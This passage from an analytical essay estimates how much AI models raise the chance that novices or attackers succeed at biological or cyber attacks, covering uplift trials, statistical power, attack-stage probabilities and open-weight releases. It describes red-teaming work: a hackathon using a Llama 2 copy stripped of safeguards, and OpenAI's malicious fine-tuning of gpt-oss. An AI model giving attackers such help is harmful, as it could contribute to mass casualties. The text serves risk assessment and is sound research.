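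Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. From a baseline of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise to 12.3%, and an odds ratio of 3 means a rise to 17.4%. So if the models had nearly doubled novices' success rate, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. The trial was planned to have 90% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.9, but the low completion rate cut that to roughly 70%.

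The test had about an 8% chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point (author's calculation). Since it gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time when there is no effect, it could barely distinguish a rise of that size from no effect.

The number of people needed in each group to detect a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ with 80% power is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

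The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Rise in completion (author's calculations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 6.6% to 27% | about 50 |
| 6.6% to 13.2% | about 320 |
| 6.6% to 7.6% | about 10,000 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
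| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A one-sided test like the one in the trial would need about a fifth fewer participants. A rise of one percentage point is easier to detect from 1% than from 6.6%, because there is less random variation when nearly everyone fails. That advantage disappears if the model multiplies the success rate by a fixed ratio. Doubling a success rate of 0.1% adds only a tenth of a point, and detecting that would take 47,000 novices, more than any laboratory is going to recruit.

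The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 a participant, according to Righetti, a co-author who wrote about it for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. At that rate, a trial with two groups of 10,000 would cost about $250 million. The actual cost would be lower because much of it is fixed, but nobody has run an uplift study on anything like this scale.

### The opposite mistake

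The trial is still informative. Even an underpowered study makes some effect sizes implausible, though it doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions that 77 people made before the trial's results came out. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% completion with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters closest, at 8% and 16%. All three groups overestimated the novices' completion rates in both arms of the trial and expected the models to help.

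We can judge how much the trial should change these opinions by asking how likely each made its result. The table gives the chance that no more than four of 77 people would finish if each opinion were right.

| True completion rate with AI (author's calculations) | Chance of 4 or fewer completions |
|---|---|
| 6.6%, no change from the internet group's rate | 42% |
| 7.6%, one point higher | 30% |
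| 12.3%, an odds ratio of 2 | 3% |
| 16%, the superforecasters' median | 0.4% |
| 27%, the median of all forecasters | one in a million |

The trial is strong evidence against large effects but almost no help in telling small ones apart. Anyone who believed the 27% should abandon it, and the superforecasters' 16% is now hard to defend. But the first two rows are nearly the same, so someone who already thought the models added about one point has hardly any reason to change their mind.

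The trial therefore rules out, with reasonable confidence, a gain of ten points or more for novices like these working for eight weeks with mid-2025 models. A gain of five points is unlikely but within the interval. The results are not precise enough to distinguish a gain of one or two points from no gain or a small loss.

The internet group's low completion rate is also evidence about expected harm, because the same relative uplift adds less to a lower baseline. Doubling a 12% completion rate adds 12 percentage points, while doubling a 6.6% rate adds only 6.6. People who expected novices to do well with a search engine overestimated both the baseline risk and the uplift.

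Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A drop of this size seems about right for a trial that ruled out large uplift for one kind of attacker.

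### Getting more out of the same data

Completing all three tasks is a crude measure, because someone who nearly finished counts the same as someone who gave up on the first day. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at each task separately and at progress within it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gain in percentage points was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant. The AI group did slightly worse in cloning, the DNA assembly task.

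The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four tasks. This count overstates the evidence because the same people pass through the steps in order, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. A fairer summary comes from a statistical model of this progress, which gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

They then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with weak assumptions about the effect and updates them with the data. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The 2.62 matches the upper end of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The probability that AI raises success on such a task was about 85%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

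This pooled estimate is probably the best single number from the trial, since it uses far more of the data than the nine completions alone. It is weaker evidence than a planned result because Hong and colleagues designed the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar. If AI helps with growing cells but not with assembling DNA, as seems possible from the raw figures, an average over tasks may not describe its effect on either one.

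### Why novices did much better at a computer

A second study from February 2026 seems to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices got about 5% right with the internet alone and over 17% when they also had AI models. With AI models, they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison.

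Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. A calculation of harm needs the ratio of the two success rates, which is about 3.4. That is still well above 2.62, the upper end of the interval in the laboratory trial, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two studies.

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap between the two studies' results. In the computer study, participants had to give answers, which the models were good at producing. On many of the problems, the models alone scored higher than novices did with their help, so a participant could gain a lot just by passing on what a model wrote. In the laboratory study, participants had to carry out the work by hand over several weeks, and one bad step could spoil the rest. Both groups in that study named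 YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The computer study could also detect an effect with fewer people. It had 57 participants, but ten of them each worked through many questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so their results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. The laboratory trial recorded its main outcome as a single yes or no for each person, and 144 of the 153 results were no.

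The laboratory novices failed partly because they chose the wrong materials, not only because they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the cloning task, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% suggested by the original count. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues show that the models frequently gave wrong advice on a step that needed no manual skill, and that 2026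 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial's cell culture results support this argument, since more than half of the novices succeeded without AI, contrary to what Hong and colleagues had expected. The results for the whole sequence support it less, since about 94% of participants failed to complete all the steps.

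### Older models and newer ones

The first null results are not good evidence about a model released in 2026, because the studies were small, tested only planning, and used models far behind today's. In early 2024, RAND compared plans for biological attacks that people had written with and without language models, and found no significant difference. OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was significant.

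According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a human uplift trial by July 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which all release open-weight models, had reported none. Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people per group. With ten people per group and a yes-or-no outcome, if nobody succeeds without the model, at least four must succeed with it for the result to be significant. Anthropic instead graded written plans on a scale, which gives much more information from a small group.

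The newer evidence also comes from written work. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Twelve people used the new model, ten used an older one and six had only the internet. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet group. They still averaged 4.3 errors that would each have made the whole procedure fail, compared with 6.6 for the older model, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

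A trial with 18 people in the two groups found a significant effect, and one with 153 didn't. Significance depends on the size of the effect and the precision of the measurement, neither of which is the same as danger. A protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work any better than one with seven, but it may be easier to repair, and a trend in the number of errors can give warning before anyone succeeds. None of 12 people produced a complete protocol, but by the exact form of the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

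Anthropic's later statements are the developer's judgments, not trial results. In mid-2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who lack the ability to develop such weapons, and was less certain about people with some expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Hong and colleagues tested novices, so their null result doesn't contradict this.

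No one knows how a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models would turn out. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast of 7% completion with AI for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Their forecasts for the first trial had been far too high, and they may now have overcorrected. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a reason to expect a higher rate.

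### Putting the interval into the calculation

In the invented attack used earlier, three people make an attempt each year and a success kills 100,000, so each percentage point of absolute uplift adds 3,000 expected deaths a year. If the trial's result applied directly to these attackers, the estimate of −1.4 points would mean 4,200 fewer deaths a year, with an interval from 29,700 fewer to 20,700 more. Even before considering the separate problem of whether laboratory tasks predict real attacks at all, this range is useless for a decision. It is better to know that than to replace the range with a single convenient number.

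Entering zero because the result was not significant is a convenient shortcut, and so is entering +6.9 points because the trial "could not rule it out." The upper end of an interval is barely compatible with the data, and if the analyst uses it for every factor, the errors multiply. If three independent factors each have a 2.5% chance of exceeding the upper end of their range, the chance that all three do is about one in 64,000. An estimate built that way is a worst case, and nobody should present it as expected harm.

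Negative values in the interval belong in the estimate, because novices can't always tell when a model is wrong, and the cloning task shows how this can hurt their performance. An analyst who counts those values as zero, reasoning that attackers could ignore a bad model, will overestimate the harm. If the simple interval of −9 to +6 is treated as a bell curve, this adjustment turns an estimate of −1.4 points into an average of +0.9, or about 2,800 deaths a year (author's calculation). If the interval were three times as wide around the same estimate, the average would be +3.9 points, or nearly 12,000 deaths, so a less precise study would seem to predict more deaths.

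A better approach is to multiply the baseline harm by the pooled ratio, which draws on more data than the nine completions. If each of the three attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding without the model, the baseline is 3,000 expected deaths a year, and a ratio of 1.42 adds 1,260. The ratio's interval, 0.74 to 2.62, corresponds to a range from 780 fewer deaths to 4,860 more. This range is much narrower than the one based on percentage points, partly because of the additional data and partly because a low baseline limits what a given ratio can add. The calculation assumes that the ratio, not the difference in points, carries over from the laboratory to the attack.

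If the uplift is independent of the other factors, an analyst needs only the average of its distribution to calculate the expected value. The full interval matters for showing how far off the total might be and for combining this uncertainty with the uncertainty about attempts and deaths. The analyst can do this by drawing the uplift ratio and the other factors at random from their full distributions, multiplying them, and repeating the process thousands of times.

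The interval covers only chance in who signed up and which group they landed in, not the difference between students in 2025 and attackers in 2026. METR notes that a trial may understate what a model can do in practice because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other people may need months to build useful tools on top of it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the models identify mistakes. Hong and colleagues checked this for cell culture and found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed. An analyst who wants to allow for better users or better models should explicitly widen the distribution and explain why, rather than quietly move to the top of the published interval.

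### Testing whether an effect is small

A trial can produce positive evidence that uplift is small, but it needs a different test. Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which tests the assumption that there is no benefit. An equivalence test instead tests the assumption that there is an important difference. Researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the smallest effect that would matter. They conclude that the two groups are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each.) If only harmful uplift matters, only the upper end needs to be below $+\delta$, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

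In this kind of test, a small or careless study makes it harder to claim safety, because a wide confidence interval won't fit inside the margin. In a superiority trial, by contrast, a wide interval makes "no significant effect" more likely.

The upper end of the 90% interval in the laboratory trial is about +5 points (author's calculation). The trial would have passed with a margin of ten points and failed with a margin of one. But Hong and colleagues set no margin beforehand, and anyone choosing a margin after seeing the data can always make it wide enough for the trial to pass.

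If the true effect is zero and both groups succeed with probability $p$, a one-sided test of this kind has 80% power when each group has about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\;2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people. At a baseline of 6.6%, a ten-point margin needs 76 people per group, which happens to be the size of the actual trial. A five-point margin needs about 300, and a one-point margin about 7,600.

The margin should be $\delta = H_{\max}/(A\,h)$, where $H_{\max}$ is the most harm per year that someone is prepared to accept, $A$ is again the number of attempts, and $h$ is the harm from one success. In the invented fraud example, with 10,000 attempts at $100,000 each, a limit of $10 million a year gives a margin of one percentage point. With the 2% baseline success rate, a trial would need about 2,400 people per group, which is conceivable for a task that people can do online. In the mass-casualty example,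 a limit of 300 expected deaths a year gives a margin of 0.1 percentage points, and with a 1% baseline the trial would need about 120,000 people per group. For attacks of that kind, no feasible trial that measures complete success can show that the uplift is small enough. The evidence has to come from intermediate steps, which many more people complete, and from arguments about how those steps combine.

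Even a well-designed equivalence trial covers only the models its participants used. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. In a proposal for METR, Righetti suggests running large trials about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. He limits this schedule to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a closed model after a bad result. With an open-weight model, copies would already be in circulation by the time a bad result arrived.

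## From a study result to the chance that an attack succeeds

An uplift study measures how well people do one part of an attack. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, tested only laboratory work. An attacker has to get through every stage, so an analyst must convert the result before using it as $\Delta p$.

### Multiplying the stages

If an attack has $k$ stages, its success probability is

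$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that an attacker completes the first stage. Each later factor is the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier stages also completes the next one.

In a hypothetical attack with three stages, 90% of attackers produce a workable plan, 5% of those succeed at the technical work, and 40% of those carry out the rest, so 1.8% succeed overall. If a model raises success at the technical work from 5% to 6%, overall success rises to 2.16%. The gain of one percentage point at the technical stage adds only 0.36 points overall, because the combined success rate for the other two stages is 36% (0.9 × 0.4). But success becomes 1.2 times as likely both at the technical stage and overall. An analyst can therefore apply a ratio from one stage to the whole attack, provided that success rates at the other stages stay the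 same, but can't do this with a percentage-point gain.

A model can add only a little at a stage where most people already succeed. In this example, perfect help with planning would raise the overall chance only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while doubling success at the technical work would raise it to 3.6%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Language models already help a great deal with finding information, but the physical stages limit the chance of completing an attack, so large gains at the early stages may matter little unless the later ones get easier too.

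Modest gains at several stages can compound. If a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, it multiplies the overall chance by 1.4³, or about 2.7. Studies of the three stages might each be too small to distinguish a 1.4-fold gain from random variation, and anyone who treated their null results as evidence of no gain would miss this near-tripling.

Compounding is stronger in longer chains. Righetti considers a laboratory protocol with 14 hard steps. Someone who fails 3% of the time at each step, an error rate seen in surgery, completes the protocol 65% of the time. Someone who fails 30% of the time, a standard figure for unfamiliar and complex tasks, completes it 0.7% of the time. Halving the errors at every step would raise the first person's chance to 81%. It would raise the second person's chance to 10%, a 15-fold gain (author's calculations). These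 figures assume that the steps are independent, but they rarely are. Righetti points out that a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably good at the eleventh.

Dependence of this kind can remove the compounding. Suppose that 10% of attackers are competent and always get through all three stages, while everyone else always fails. If a model raises the competent share to 14%, a study of any one stage would find a 1.4-fold gain, and overall success would rise by the same factor, from 10% to 14%. If the stages were independent with the same pass rates, overall success would rise 2.7-fold, from 0.1% to 0.27%. Dependence lowers the ratio here but raises the absolute gain from 0.17 to 4 percentage points, because far more attackers succeed even without the model.

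The laboratory trial shows no sign of full compounding, since its pooled estimate of the gain was 1.32 for the three core tasks together, lower than the 1.42 for a single typical task.

The number of steps in an attack also affects who is likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model many weak actors and a few powerful ones, with an actor's chance of succeeding at each step rising with power along an S-shaped curve. If an attack takes many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. An AI model that makes several steps trivial would have much the same effect as removing them.

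### How long attackers keep trying

Good advice is no use to an attacker who has already given up. Righetti's estimate that half of would-be attackers drop out with each doubling of effort amounts to

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{t}$$

where $S(t)$ is the share still trying after $t$ months, among people who put in at least one. About 32% last three months. Righetti is quite unsure of the rate, and the 90% range around the 8% who last a year runs from 2% to 30%.

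Rose Hadshar estimated the length of two small sets of plots: 13 that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and 14 lone-wolf plots that mostly involved explosives. At least 46% of the CBRN plots lasted three months, and at least 23% lasted a year. For the lone-wolf plots, the figures were at least 67% and at least 7%. Many of the plots ended in arrest, so these figures may understate how long people were willing to continue, but they may also overstate it, because someone who loses interest after a month rarely appears in a database. Dieters and people with New Year's resolutions tend to last longer than Righetti's estimate, but their task is easier.

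Righetti uses an invented example to show why persistence matters. Of ten would-be attackers, eight would work for one month and two for three months. One month allows one attempt with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts with a 50% chance in total. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three attempts into one month, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.5, or 5, without anyone becoming more determined.

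### Success in the laboratory

The experts and forecasters in Righetti's survey gave someone with a STEM bachelor's degree a median 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. The table combines these answers with the persistence estimates, on the assumption that nobody succeeds in under three months.

| Time before giving up (author's calculations) | Share of attackers | Chance of laboratory success | Contribution to the total |
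|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

The total is close to the 1% that Righetti adopts for this group, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 4%. More than half of the expected successes come from the 8% of attackers who last at least a year. Righetti's calculation, which uses slightly different inputs, puts their share at 63%.

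Help therefore adds much only if it reaches people who give up early. Doubling the success rate of those who last a year would raise the total only from about 1.0% to 1.5%. If everyone who lasts three months could do as well as someone who now takes a year, the total would be 2.2%, and if everyone who lasts one month could, it would be 7%. Righetti concludes that a model would need to speed novices up considerably within the first three to six months to have a large effect, and regards this as a comparatively high threshold. The laboratory trial tested roughly the right period, since its 39 four-hour sessions add up to about a month of full-time work.

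Righetti's main AI scenario doesn't seem to follow this reasoning fully. Righetti supposes a trial in which AI enables ten more in every hundred STEM graduates to make a virus within three months, then raises the whole group's laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. But Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers would last three months. Adding ten percentage points for just those attackers would raise the group's rate to about 4% (author's calculation). The 11% could still be right if AI also helps people who would stop sooner, keeps more of them working, or adds more than ten points for those who work longer.

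Righetti uses a laboratory success rate of 20% for people with a PhD in wet-lab biology, with a range from 5% to 50%. The survey implied about 11%, while an earlier panel of 12 experts estimated 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought even these PhDs would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

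### Success outside the laboratory

Operational success covers the stages a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a workplace, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Of the people who could do the laboratory work, Righetti estimates that 65% of the PhDs (range 40% to 100%) and 26% of the others (range 10% to 70%) would get through these stages.

The 26% is roughly in line with past cases, since 10 of the 48 individuals in the University of Maryland database who tried to obtain a biological agent succeeded. But Righetti doesn't use the figure consistently. The text describes an upward adjustment from about 20% to 50%, the detailed tables use 26%, and the executive summary uses 33%. Some tables also label these numbers as the share of attackers who would be stopped, although the calculations use them as the share who get through.

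Righetti made the upward adjustment because the same qualities help attackers in the laboratory and at the later stages. Suppose that 10 of every 100 attackers are capable, with a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 60% chance of then completing the later stages, while the other 90 have chances of 0.1% and 15%. Averaged over all 100 attackers, the chances are 1.1% and about 20%. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.21% chance that an attack succeeds, but the correct figure is 0.61%. Most of the people who succeed in the laboratory are capable, so 56% of them complete the later stages, not 20%. If laboratory success were mostly luck, the adjustment would be unnecessary.

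A model can change this conditional probability even if it helps only with laboratory work. Suppose it raises the laboratory success rate of the 90 less capable people from 0.1% to 5%. The whole group's laboratory success rate rises fivefold, to 5.5%. But most of those who succeed in the laboratory are now less capable people, so the share who go on to complete the remaining steps falls from 56% to 23%. Overall success only doubles, to 1.3%, whereas an analyst who kept the 56% would have predicted 3.1%. Righetti leaves operational success unchanged in the AI scenario, assuming that AI's help with planning roughly cancels this effect. It may do so, but nobody has measured whether it does.

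With Righetti's figures, a STEM graduate who makes a serious attempt has a 0.26% chance of getting through both the laboratory and the operational stages (1% × 26%). If the laboratory trial's pooled ratio of 1.42 applied to this person, the chance would rise to 0.37%, a gain of 0.11 percentage points. Across the ratio's interval, the change ranges from −0.07 to +0.42 points (author's calculations). The upper limit of the trial's main result, +6.9 points, is 16 times the top of that range. For the overall chance to rise by one full percentage point, laboratory success would have to rise from 1% to almost 5%, and this calculation ignores the chance that the virus fails to spread.

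### How trial participants differ from attackers

The ratio may not apply to attackers at all. The trial differed from a real attack in many ways, and these differences don't all bias the result in the same direction.

| Difference | In the laboratory trial | Likely error if applied to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a completion bonus; average attendance of 37 sessions out of 39 | Success too high for attackers who lose interest, too low for the most determined |
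| Time | 156 hours, with no study outside the sessions | Success too low for people who work longer; effect on uplift unclear |
| Materials | An equipped laboratory and a stock that included the right materials | Success too high |
| Tasks | Separate tasks, some of them simplified | Success too high |
| Help from other people | No messaging and no posting on forums | Success too low; uplift perhaps too high, because people could replace some of the AI's help |
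| Skill with AI | Four hours of training | Uplift probably too low |
| Age of the models | Mid-2025 | Uplift too low for newer models |
| Specialised training | General-purpose models only | Uplift too low if attackers have a model trained for the task |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Little error for an open-weight model |

The trial's completion rates are a poor estimate of an attacker's baseline because the trial supplied materials and simplified the tasks. The differences in AI skill and models mostly affect uplift, and mostly increase it. It therefore makes sense to take the baseline from elsewhere and the uplift ratio from the trial, with a wider margin of error above the ratio than below it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and mention that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols.

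The evidence for a large correction for AI skill is mixed. Novices in the computer study by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models alone, so more skilled users could presumably get better results from the models, but heavier users in the laboratory trial did no better at growing cells. Safeguards may matter less than expected even for closed models, since 89.6% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them.

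A trial of novices also can't supply the ratio for other groups. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into practical capacity. Insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. Well-equipped teams may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a high baseline, but more in absolute terms. The formula for expected harm has a separate $p_g$ for each group, and each $p_g$ needs its own evidence.

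### The tacit-knowledge objection

Sceptics doubt that AI's help with information makes much difference to the later stages. Their main reason is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. In the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade learned through something like an apprenticeship. Some of Righetti's interviewees similarly said that new students need months to carry out protocols, even under supervision.

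People have also underestimated this barrier before. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, listed as a myth the idea that amateur biology could give terrorists the knowledge and tools they need. They quote a 2003 article predicting that home molecular laboratories were not far off, and a 2008 article imagining that almost anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. No known epidemic since then has started in a home laboratory.

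*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument as it applies to AI. Finding information is an early stage of an attack, and nobody is harmed until someone makes and releases a dangerous biological agent. The later stages require equipment, materials and the practical skills, which by some estimates only about 30,000 people in the world have. There was no comparison group using only the internet in an early, alarming-sounding study in which students used chatbots to plan an attack. None of the three studies with such a group reported a clearly significant gain from using chatbots. When the paper was written, no study had shown that better information leads to more success at later stages. AI tools built for biology need expert users and scarce data, and often perform poorly outside simulations.

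Peppin and colleagues conclude that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, and they call for analysis of the whole chain, from obtaining materials to releasing the biological agent. They don't extend this conclusion to future models, and they say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk.

The call for whole-chain analysis is right, and any estimate of $p$ needs it. But information being only one stage doesn't justify entering zero for AI's effect. The other stages shrink the gain in percentage points but leave the ratio unchanged, unless nearly everyone already gets through the information stage. Without studies of the later stages, AI's effect on them is unknown and can't be assumed to be zero.

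The evidence on tacit knowledge has also changed since 2024. Novices in the laboratory trial found it easier than expected to grow cells, a skill that supposedly has to be learned from a mentor, and the AI group managed it about six days sooner. Righetti notes that many standard examples of tacit knowledge come from the 1980s and 1990s, before simpler protocols, commercial kits and video tutorials. AI systems also do well on questions that virologists wrote to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that AI could help pass on tacit knowledge by presenting information in a context that suits the learner, but the study was too small for statistically significant results.

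Some people argue that a protein-design model such as ESM3 adds meaningful risk only if it can affect the whole chain of steps in an attack by itself. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) replies with Sandberg and Nelson's result that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. This reply is sound if those steps were stopping attackers, but if 99% of attackers fail at some other step, they will still fail there.

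The dispute is therefore about whether AI can help at the stages where attackers now fail. If the uplift is modest, the answer changes the total by about a factor of two. A 1.4-fold gain at one of three independent stages multiplies the chance of overall success by 1.4, and the same gain at all three multiplies it by 2.7. Uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack is far larger. But if future models made success five times as likely at each stage they affect, the sceptics, who expect help at one stage, would estimate a fivefold increase, and their critics, who expect it at all three, would estimate a 125-fold increase. Studies that measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends, would then be much more useful than another overall completion rate.

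## Separating what an open-weight release adds

Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. Their comparison measures what AI adds overall. A single release usually adds less, because an attacker who can't get one model will use another. To estimate the harm from one release, an analyst has to decide what attackers would have used without it.

### What attackers would otherwise use

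In the earlier invented example of computer fraud, attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and each success causes a loss of $100,000. Suppose that 2.0% of attempts would succeed without any AI, and 2.5% succeed when attackers have a newly released open-weight model. Closed models with working safeguards would raise the 2.0% to 2.1%, because they still help with ordinary writing and coding that nobody could recognise as part of a fraud. The open models already available would raise it to 2.4%.

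| What attackers would use instead (invented numbers) | Success rate without the release | Uplift from the release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0% | 0.5 points | $5 million |
| Closed models with working safeguards | 2.1% | 0.4 points | $4 million |
| Open models already available | 2.4% | 0.1 points | $1 million |

The right figure depends on the decision. A government considering limits on all open releases should use the $4 million, since attackers would then have only closed models. A developer deciding whether to release one more model should use the $1 million. The $5 million is the harm from attackers having AI at all, which no decision about a single model could prevent.

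If an existing open model is just as useful to attackers, the new one adds almost no expected harm unless it is cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. The closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A model that is no more capable than its rivals could still lead to more attempted attacks if it were that much cheaper.

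In a well-known 2023 hackathon, participants pretended to be planning to obtain a pandemic influenza virus and put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The original mostly refused, while a copy without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. The organisers concluded that releasing the weights of more advanced models would spread the knowledge needed to obtain pandemic viruses. But the information was already public, and no group worked with a search engine alone. The hackathon therefore showed how much the safeguards withheld, but not how much the model would help attackers beyond what they could already find.

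### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a much more careful comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at biology and at hacking, and kept those versions private. They were imitating a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

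OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in protocols, troubleshooting, and written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The specially trained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, but had a clear lead only in troubleshooting. It was about level with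 Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding mistakes. On further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model.

The hacking tests were competition puzzles and five small simulated networks, and o3 was the only comparison. Special training hardly improved the scores, which stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

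Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. When the researchers published the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they described the net new harm as limited (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026).

That seems a fair reading of the comparison with other open models. If anything, the study overstates the difference, because the other models didn't get the same special training. A determined attacker could have given them that training too, so the real baseline was higher than their scores.

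The biology comparison with o3 may understate what an open model adds. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that complied with harmful requests, as an upper limit on the help an attacker might get by bypassing its safeguards. If those safeguards worked, attackers were getting far less help from o3 than this, and an open model slightly worse than the compliant version could still add a good deal. This hardly matters for hacking, because the public version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

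None of these scores is a probability that an attack succeeds, so three to five points on SecureBio's tests can't go into the formula as three to five percentage points of $\Delta p$. The study included no trial with people that could be used to convert test points into $\Delta p$.

### Open models in late 2026

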